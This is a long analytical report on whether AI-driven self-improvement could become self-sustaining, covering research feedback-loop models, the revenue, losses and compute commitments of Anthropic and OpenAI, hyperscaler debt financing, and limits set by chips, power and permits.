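Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, try to measure the feedback before AI has automated everything. Their basic model has two algorithmic loops. In the first, better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, usually for the worse. In the second, which they call the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps to improve the algorithms. Acceleration can sustain itself on fixed compute and human labour if the two loops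 are strong enough together. (Other loops run through revenue and the wider economy, which pay for more compute.)

They rewrite the condition as a product of three quantities, which has to exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from algorithms

The first is essentially r. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Based on past data, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort, so those 4.5 points have to make research twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

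The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. To meet the condition, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the gain would be about 4% per point.

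This is why they judge that the loops do not yet sustain themselves, but the margin is thin. One recent estimate they cite puts total algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the fourfold figure would already pass. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would mean lower returns and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Writing for METR, two of them call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

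Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. But an acceleration could start and then stop. If AI could improve only some of the algorithms involved in training, the others would eventually use most of the compute. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at best become twice as fast.

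In one METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Their first improvements were cheap, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The experiment covered only one task, and the agents' cost curve comes from a single run. If the pattern holds generally, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would gain little by running more copies of the same model and would need better models.

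A funding cut need not stop an acceleration already under way. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a reproduction number like the one for epidemics. The number compares how much research productivity each improvement adds with how much harder the next one is to find, and improvements build on each other when it is above 1. In his simplest model, more spending speeds up research but also uses up the available ideas faster, so the number does not change. By the same reasoning, a funding cut would slow research without lowering the number.

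In Burtsev's model, more money could not speed up self-improvement indefinitely, because gains multiply by no more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. If the number were 1.5 and a new model took six months, gains could grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, whatever the budget. Training runs alone can take three months or more. The reproduction number also falls in the model if experimental capacity runs short, because less of each improvement reaches the next model. A severe enough cut in compute could therefore still end self-improvement.

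### Are ideas the real limit?

Thorstad thinks the main obstacles are technical, and gives figures showing that good ideas have become harder to find. In the United States, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that this decline comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

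The usual reply is that r already includes the decline. In the semiconductor example, returns were far above the threshold of 1 even though ideas became much harder to find. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over that period, or about once every two years. To sustain that pace, the industry had to increase its research effort about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort thus went with about five doublings of capacity. These returns did not lead to an explosion, because chips could not do the research themselves.

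Thorstad replies that capacity is not intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The returns condition partly avoids this objection because it counts how many AI researchers the chips can run and doesn't require each one to become twice as intelligent. But if more copies of the same model soon stop producing new ideas, as the NanoGPT agents did, the objection applies again.

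He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine tenths of a process become instantaneous and the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues reply that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They cite a model by Davidson and others in which AI automates both software and hardware research, but admit that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The model is also of limited relevance if funding stops, because a laboratory may then be unable to buy the improved hardware.

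Thorstad's arguments are strongest against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a serious problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Even a tenfold acceleration lasting a few years would be dramatic.

His evidence also suggests that money matters, since the semiconductor industry overcame increasingly difficult problems by spending much more on research. Where ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires a growing budget, and losing funding does more harm. Money stops mattering only where further progress is impossible, for example because an algorithm is already as fast as it can be.

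### AI-led research in 2026

Laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Claude completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

These shares are a poor guide to speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Thorstad's arithmetic. Claude also helps with much of the rest, which may partly explain why METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher, at 1.9-fold. Even a doubling remains unproven. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not translate directly into more progress.

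AI also seems to be getting better at deciding what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

The returns condition assumes full automation, which is still some way off. OpenAI's agents fail more than half of the research tasks that take a person several hours, and GPT-6 Astra fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

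All of these measurements come from companies that were adding compute, so they cannot show how AI-led research would progress on a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each research team gets, then compare the results. This would be expensive, so they also suggest a much cheaper survey asking managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both.

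## Whether AI revenue could replace outside investors

A laboratory that builds better AI can sell it and spend the earnings on more chips, which help it build still better AI. Economists call this an economic feedback loop. It keeps adding to the stock of chips, whereas the algorithmic loop can in principle run on a fixed stock. If the economic loop is strong enough, AI revenue funds self-improvement, and investors can no longer slow it down by withholding money.

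### When a whole economy reinvests

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models this loop for the whole economy. AI takes over some of people's work, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for chips that run more AI. Ordinary investment has diminishing returns. An accounting firm with one accountant, for example, gains little from a tenth computer. But if the computers can do the accounting, each new computer also adds an accountant.

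In a second, technological loop, AI also does research, which improves algorithms and chips so that each dollar buys more AI. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. "Explosive" means that the growth rate keeps rising, so that in theory output becomes infinite at a finite date, called a singularity.

Whether the economy meets this condition depends on labour's share of income, on how quickly returns diminish in fields such as algorithms and chip design, and on the share of tasks that AI has automated. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plainer account of the same work, that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough. Hardware research matters most because its returns have diminished so slowly. Automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on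 explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the singularity arrives within six years.

The 13% threshold rests on the generous assumption that the elasticity of substitution between human and AI tasks is 1, which means that work only people can do never limits total output. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, though fast enough automation could overcome them, and their six-year simulation leaves them out. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold might need many decades to get close to a singularity.

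The simulation doesn't show whether anyone would want to pay for the chips. An investor cares about what a laboratory can charge, which may be much less than what its customers gain. Suppose that $3 billion of chips would save customers $10 billion, but competition forces the laboratory to sell the service for $2 billion. The economy would be better off with the chips, but the investor would lose $1 billion. So investment in AI could stay well below the best level for the economy, even if automation is as valuable as the model suggests.

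### One company's loop

The same equations can describe a single company if its revenue takes the place of national output. Cunningham and colleagues regard this smaller loop as self-evidently at work already, and think it could speed up AI progress even without much effect on the wider economy. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration adds up three terms:

algorithmic loop + revenue spent on training + revenue spent on research > 1

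The first term is the core algorithmic loop, which is about 0.6 on their figures for Anthropic (9% divided by the 15% needed). The second is how much revenue rises when the company spends more on training compute and data and gets a better model. The third is the effect of better algorithms on revenue, multiplied by the effect of more research compute on algorithms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% more training compute raises a company's revenue by 3%, which makes the second term 0.3. Suppose also that a 10% improvement in algorithms raises revenue by 3%, and that 10% more research compute eventually improves the algorithms by 6%. The first term is then 0.6, the third is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, and the total is 1.08. The company's progress accelerates, though it would have faded with better algorithms alone. If revenue responded half as strongly, the total would be only 0.84, and the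 company would need outside capital to keep up its pace.

Nobody has good estimates of these responses. Cunningham and colleagues count five quantities that researchers would have to measure to apply the condition. They assume that a company's compute grows in proportion to its revenue, and that it can buy more chips without much affecting their price. They left the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect the larger ones to work more slowly than the algorithmic loop.

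### The financing gap

Even a company with a strong loop has to pay for research before the research earns anything. Suppose a laboratory plans to spend 20 on research in the first year and triple that every year, but starts with only 10 in cash for it. How the shortfall changes after the first year depends on how fast the cash grows.

| Year | Planned budget | Cash if it quadruples yearly | Gap | Cash if it doubles yearly | Gap |
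|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 180 | 160 | 20 | 40 | 140 |
| 4 | 540 | 640 | surplus of 100 | 80 | 460 |

If cash quadruples, the laboratory needs 50 from investors over three years and then nothing. If cash doubles, it needs 650 over four years, and the gap is still widening.

If investors refuse to fill the gap, the laboratory can spend only its cash. In the first case, its budget is half the planned amount in the first year, two thirds in the second and eight ninths in the third. It reaches a budget of 60 about three and a half months late and has caught up with the plan by the fourth year. In the second case, its budget doubles each year instead of tripling, so the delay keeps growing. It reaches 60 about 19 months late and 540 almost three years late.

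These delays are probably underestimates, because cash in the example grows at the same rate whether or not the laboratory cuts its research. A laboratory that cuts research may fall behind its rivals, lose customers and have even less to spend.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Real accounts don't separate the research budget this neatly, but they show how close a company is to covering its own costs. Anthropic published its finances on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). A week later Anthropic added its third-quarter results, which brought revenue for the first nine months of 2026 to $33.2 billion.

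The net loss for those nine months was $104 billion, but most of it came from accounting adjustments rather than from running the business. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes about $94.3 billion to an adjustment mainly on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As investors valued Anthropic more highly, those shares became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash. Another $10.4 billion came mostly from the accounting for its financing agreements with partners. The operating loss, which is the amount by which running costs exceeded revenue, was only $1.3 billion, down from $5.2 billion in the same months of 2025.

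Anthropic has come close to covering its costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year, and that it made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as blaming $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges involved no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The compute is the more serious problem. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter,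 more than in the whole first half. A company that needs chips sooner than it planned has to pay extra for them, so each dollar of new revenue buys less compute than the single-company model assumes.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times as high as a year earlier, and its spending on compute and infrastructure was about five times as high. On that comparison, it resembles the laboratory whose cash quadruples. The comparison with the previous quarter is less favourable, because revenue rose 47% while operating expenses rose about 65%. Both spending figures combine research with the cost of serving customers, so neither shows how the research budget changed.

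By 10 November, Anthropic had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs on to 2045. The total excludes agreements without fixed amounts, under which a further $150 to $175 billion could fall due, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

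Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, compared with the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. It therefore holds a large reserve of outside capital that investors can no longer withdraw. If they refused to put in more, the company could use this reserve to cover its financing gap for a while.

### OpenAI's larger gap

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, when it lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) puts the loss at about $38.5 billion. The two figures are compatible. Spending of $34 billion less revenue of $13 billion leaves a loss of $21 billion, so the larger figure evidently includes items outside the running of the business,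 as Anthropic's loss does.

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Revenue had risen by about half since the second quarter, while the loss had grown by only 8%.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Zitron saw audited accounts for 2025, and writes that the Financial Times verified them independently. OpenAI's figures for 2026 come from press reports and are unaudited. Anthropic's results for 2026 are official but also unaudited. Its annual results up to 2025 should be more reliable, because US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus.

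Forecasts for 2027 give a better idea of how far the two companies still depend on investors, although both come from interested parties. The Anthropic forecast is from Goldman Sachs, the bank leading the company's share sale. *Goldman Sachs enorma prognos* (2026), from the Swedish business site Realtid, relays it from the Financial Times. The OpenAI forecast is from people familiar with the company's finances, cited by The Information on 1 December and reported in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The cash outflow in the table is the amount by which a company's spending, including on long-lived assets, exceeds what its business brings in.

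| Billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.6 | 13.1 |
| Operating loss, 2025 | 8.1 | about 21 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 10 |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| Forecast revenue, 2027 | 136 | 105 |
| Forecast cash outflow, 2027 | 65.7 | 40 |

If total spending is roughly revenue plus outflow, Anthropic would spend about $200 billion in 2027 and OpenAI about $145 billion. Without reserves or new investors, Anthropic would have to cut its spending by about a third and OpenAI by more than a quarter. OpenAI would be less dependent on outside money than it is this year. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $35 billion, so the same calculation gives a cut of more than half. Anthropic would become more dependent because it is expanding so fast, after its revenue roughly covered its spending for most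 of 2026.

Companies could make the cuts mainly in research, to protect revenue, but their reserves would postpone them. Anthropic's reserves could easily cover the forecast outflow for 2027, although Goldman expects its cash flow to stay negative until 2030. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and was on course to use it up by 2028, according to a company presentation described in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). In the same presentation, OpenAI expected to take in $840 billion between 2026 and 2030 and to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure, which would leave no revenue for salaries.

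### Will revenue keep up with capability?

All of these forecasts assume that better AI will keep earning more, but AI may improve mainly at work that brings in little money. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that customers pay for. AI makes progress most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in code optimisation and much of mathematics. A laboratory could therefore have an excellent automated researcher but no product that hospitals or law firms would pay much more for. The algorithmic loop would speed up, but the company would need investors' money to buy the chips.

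Competition is the other reason. Mint argued in January 2026 that no laboratory could keep an advantage for long, that costs were rising at least as fast as revenue, and that the promised gains in business productivity had yet to arrive. OpenAI has since been cutting its prices to compete with Anthropic and with cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI может «сжечь» $280 млрд до 2030 года*. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) points out that these customers probably include other laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers, so some of Anthropic's revenue may come from companies trying to catch up with it.

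So far, revenue has grown much faster than these arguments would suggest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion over that period, so the price cuts reduced the gain by only about a tenth. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year. Growth then held up in October. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, a recent month's sales scaled up to a full year, rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in a month, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. That is also more than fourfold a year, and faster than the three- to fourfold annual growth in laboratories' compute up to 2025.

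Mint's complaint about costs therefore no longer fits Anthropic over the past year, though it does fit the latest quarter. The complaint about competition is harder to dismiss, because a few months of fast growth cannot show what prices will be once several companies offer models good enough for most customers. Goldman itself expects Anthropic's revenue to grow only about 2.6-fold in 2027 and less than twofold in each of the following two years.

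The investors and customers also overlap more than the loop suggests. The Business Times' *AI giants' funding ambitions test Wall Street's appetite for risk* (2026) notes that supplier finance is growing. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. A loss of confidence in AI could lead some of these companies to reduce their investment and their promotion of Anthropic's products at the same time.

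Anthropic's signed contracts make growth more urgent. About $451.6 billion of its commitments falls due by the end of 2030, with $70.7 billion due in the first year and an average of about $117 billion a year after that. If yearly revenue stayed at October's level of $81 billion, Anthropic couldn't pay for the compute it had already ordered, let alone its staff. At the third quarter's rate of growth, yearly revenue would pass $117 billion in about three months. Long-term contracts give Anthropic cheaper chips, but they also keep it from buying less compute, which would be the easiest way to survive without investors.

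## How much private capital there is, and when chips and power run out first

Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, and little of that compute exists yet. A hyperscaler or a neocloud usually has to buy the chips and put up a building with enough electricity to run them. Hyperscalers used to pay for this out of their profits, but in 2026 they began to borrow heavily, so the supply of compute now depends much more on lenders. It also depends on how many chips the factories can make and how much power the grid can deliver. Where chips or power limit the supply more than money does, a loss of funding may do little to reduce it.

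### From profits to debt

S&P Global expects six American cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) to spend $1.3 trillion on capex in 2027, nearly three times as much as in 2025, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (徐, 2026). *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve finding that strong cash flow had limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow until this year.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capex. In 2026 it turned negative at most hyperscalers, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) review covered in Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. Amazon's capex exceeded its operating cash flow by $42.4 billion in the year to September, even though its cloud and retail businesses are profitable. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capex in 2026, and 徐 reports that the market expects more than $300 billion for 2027.

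Bonds have filled much of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold $194 billion of them in the first half of 2026, compared with about $108 billion in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom* (2026). By late November, hyperscalers had raised more than $300 billion in nine currencies, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which also counts other companies that borrow for advanced computing, put the total at $680 billion by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023, according to Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026).

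A company that builds on credit may have to slow down sooner than one that builds out of profits, because lenders can pull back as soon as they expect its sales to disappoint. It also still owes interest and repayments on what it has already built. The ECB also found that the debts run for longer than many of the chips will remain economically useful, so a borrower may have to pay for new chips while still paying for the old ones.

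The largest companies could nevertheless manage without lenders for some time. 许's *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”* reports a Bank of America forecast for S&P's six companies and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius. From 2026 to 2028, the eight are expected to bring in $3.3 trillion in cash from their operations and spend $3.7 trillion on capex. If they could pool their cash, they would need to cut capex by only about a tenth to avoid outside funding.

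The large companies can't pool their cash, so Microsoft's surplus doesn't help Oracle. Bank of America estimates that together they will need $1.2 to $1.5 trillion of outside money up to 2030, while their capex over the same period totals $6.9 trillion. If investors and lenders refused to provide any of that money, capex would fall by up to about a fifth, or by less if the companies stopped paying dividends and buying back shares. But these forecasts don't cover the data centres that developers build with their own loans and then lease to the large companies.

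### Shareholders, private lenders and chip makers

AI labs and neoclouds have relied on outside capital from the start. Before listing on a stock exchange, they can sell shares to venture capital firms, which specialise in young companies, and to sovereign wealth funds, which invest for governments. Afterwards, they can also sell shares to the public. ECB staff expect new listings in the United States to raise about $212 billion in 2026 across all industries, up from about $44 billion in 2025.

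Share sales depend on investors' expectations, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that current valuations assume very ambitious earnings. It adds that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Circular financing is supplier finance in which a hyperscaler or chip maker invests in its own customer, so the investor's sales don't show how much compute the customer could afford on its own.

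Hyperscalers and chip makers have invested more than $100 billion in smaller AI companies so far, according to Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, cited in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. He notes that the sums are small for the investors but critical for the recipients. A few hyperscalers and chip makers could therefore end much of the smaller companies' funding even if they were in no difficulty themselves.

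Private credit is money that investment funds and similar lenders lend directly to borrowers. Bank of America counted $256 billion of private credit and other privately arranged loans for AI in 2026, almost as much as the $259 billion of bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings. A loan becomes risky if it falls due before the data centre has earned enough to repay it, because the borrower then needs a new loan. Moody's, a rating agency, has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*.

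A lender that spreads its money over many projects can still be exposed to a single tenant. If that tenant rents several of the data centres and stops paying, all of them have less cash to repay their lenders. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su modelled this in a November working paper described in Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*. In their model, debt pays for nearly 60% of the expansion. When they removed the knock-on effects between key firms from a bad scenario, private losses fell by roughly 30%.

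Chip makers also help their customers borrow. Under a residual value guarantee, the chip maker promises to make up the difference if the resale value of the customer's chips falls too far. Under a take-or-pay contract, a buyer has to pay for an agreed amount of compute even if it goes unused. Nvidia has used this kind of contract to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum revenue for six years, which makes lenders more willing to finance them.

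A guarantee can lower borrowing costs substantially. In a $35 billion deal that Broadcom arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, the notes with Broadcom's guarantee pay 5.75% interest and the riskiest notes without it pay 8.5%, though some of the difference is due to the riskiest notes' weaker claim on the assets. Bank of America estimates that Broadcom's guarantees could reach about $370 billion by the middle of 2029 if the programme expanded to 20 gigawatts of data centres.

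A collapse in demand for AI would trigger these guarantees just as Nvidia and Broadcom were selling fewer chips. Supplier finance therefore protects small borrowers against minor setbacks but passes the losses from a general slump on to the strongest companies.

These companies' commitments are much larger than the debt on their books. The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. By the end of the year they will have about $800 billion of AI-related debt. They have also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Barr describes the combined $3 trillion as a potential maximum, and most of it would fall due over many years. But in a slump, the companies would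 have to honour these contracts before they could pay for new projects.

### How much further can spending rise?

Past investment booms don't give a clear ceiling for AI investment. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) puts AI investment at 3.6% of US output, higher than the peaks for electrification (0.5%), telecoms (1.1%) and railways (2.2%). But Barr compared the hyperscalers' total capex and borrowing since 2020 with those of telecoms companies from 1995 onwards, and found that the hyperscalers had not yet overtaken them, though they might soon. The result evidently depends on which companies and years one counts.

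The size of the economy sets a firmer limit. S&P's $1.3 trillion would be nearly 4% of US output in 2027, and it implies capex growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Three more years at that rate would bring capex to about $6.4 trillion in 2030, or about a sixth of US output even if the economy grew by 5% a year. Total US investment, including houses, roads and factories, is only about a fifth of output. The companies can raise money and build abroad, which loosens the limit somewhat. But after 2027, AI's share of output could double perhaps twice more before AI took most of what a large economy normally invests.

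Bank of America expects growth to slow well before then. Its forecast averages $1.2 trillion a year for 2026 to 2028 and $1.6 trillion for 2029 and 2030, so capex grows by only about 10% a year towards the end of the decade. This slowdown is part of why the companies' own cash nearly covers their spending.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, estimated that the compute of the largest training systems would grow about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2028, or roughly 2,000-fold in all. Most of this growth comes from bigger budgets, and by 2028 a single system would cost about $140 billion. He argued that spending could not keep growing this fast beyond about 2029 unless AI was a great commercial success. With a constant budget, compute would grow only as fast as it became cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase would then take more than 22 years, until about 2050.

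He later accepted that budgets might still rise by about 10% a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2045. Compute would then grow about 1.55-fold a year, almost the same rate that Bank of America's forecast implies for the end of the decade. By Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's rule, if compute growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.55-fold a year, time horizons would grow at about a third of their former rate.

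The second 2,000-fold increase would take even longer if flat spending on chips also slowed the fall in their price. Competition could shorten the wait by reducing chip designers' profit margins, but only once, and Nesov calculated that this would save less than three years.

Nesov's dates also assume that reinforcement learning fails to work at scale and that no other transformative advance arrives, a scenario he did not particularly expect. He made an exception for commercial success, which may already have begun. Anthropic's revenue is running at $81 billion a year, so a $140 billion system no longer looks unaffordable. But if the price of compute falls at the usual rate, the budget has to grow about 2.5-fold a year to keep compute growing 3.55-fold a year. A system would then cost about $355 billion in 2029, $900 billion in 2030 and $2.3 trillion in 2031. Even extraordinary revenue growth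 would therefore postpone the slowdown by only a few years.

Epoch AI was more optimistic about the period up to 2030. In 2024 it concluded that training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by the end of the decade if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It expected power and chip supply to be the tightest limits. The two views are mostly compatible, because Epoch asked what companies could build by 2030, while the slowdown Nesov describes would come mostly after that.

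### Longer waits for larger projects

In a later analysis, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow even if investors remained interested, because larger projects take longer to build.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
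| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. In mid-2025, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

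The delay is so long because investors do not commit all the money at once. They pay for one expansion, wait to see what it earns, and then decide about the next. If each expansion takes longer to build, they also wait longer for the evidence. Epoch's slowdown is therefore partly financial. An investor certain of the returns could order the data centre, the power plant and the chip factory on the same day, and the waits would overlap.

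Money can also shorten some of the waits. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while projects of that size normally take one to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have raised the money. Epoch considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months. It also notes that laboratories can give training a larger share of their compute, at the expense of other uses. This could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in total compute slows.

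### Chips, electricity and permission to build

Chip production has several stages, and the slowest one limits output. When Nesov and his critics discussed the question, AI used only about 5% to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. The tighter limits were memory and packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished unit. Memory comes from other manufacturers, so spending more on processors alone would not have produced many more working AI chips. If orders kept growing, TSMC's advanced lines would eventually fill up too. Epoch estimates that TSMC made one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, while a $300 billion investment might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips.

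Supplying electricity takes at least as long. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build. Meta does not expect its Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, to be ready until late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Even a site near an existing power station needs a grid connection, which the developer cannot build without the grid operator's agreement.

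State and local governments can stop a data-centre project by refusing a permit or limiting its power and water use. A larger budget may pay for lawyers or a different site, but it can't buy permission. Federal environmental reviews alone took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch thinks they would be less of an obstacle today. Political resistance also affects funding, because a data centre that never opens earns no revenue to repay its lenders. *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom* (Hill, 2026) reports that a US banking regulator listed opposition to data-centre projects among the credit risks for banks.

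Bank of America's analysts think that power, permits and construction times may hold the industry back more than a lack of capital does. If they are right, some of the money that investors now offer cannot buy additional compute for several years.

### When a funding cut only lowers prices

Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories can deliver 10 million AI chips next year and buyers have $400 billion to spend on them. Sellers can then charge $40,000 per chip. If budgets fall to $300 billion, the price falls to $30,000 and buyers still get all 10 million chips, so chip makers lose $100 billion of revenue but AI research has as much compute as before. If budgets rise to $500 billion, the price rises to $50,000 and nobody gets an extra chip. We would expect expensive short-term contracts like Anthropic's when chips are scarce.

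Sellers can respond to a spending cut by lowering prices only while they still make a profit. If each chip costs $15,000 to make, production falls once budgets drop below $150 billion. Nesov put the avoidable profit in a complete training system at no more than 60% of its cost, but a later estimate in the same discussion put Nvidia's margin at about a quarter of the cost of a data centre. On the lower estimate, a fall of more than a quarter in the industry's spending would leave chips unsold even if Nvidia gave up all its profit. Production could fall sooner if Nvidia preferred to sell fewer chips at a higher price.

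The length of a funding cut also matters, because next year's chips and power come from factories and plants that companies began building years ago. If a cut leads companies to cancel new ones, the shortage comes two to five years later, when those projects would have opened. A funding gap of a few months might therefore barely reduce compute, but one long enough to stop new chip factories would slow progress after investors had returned.

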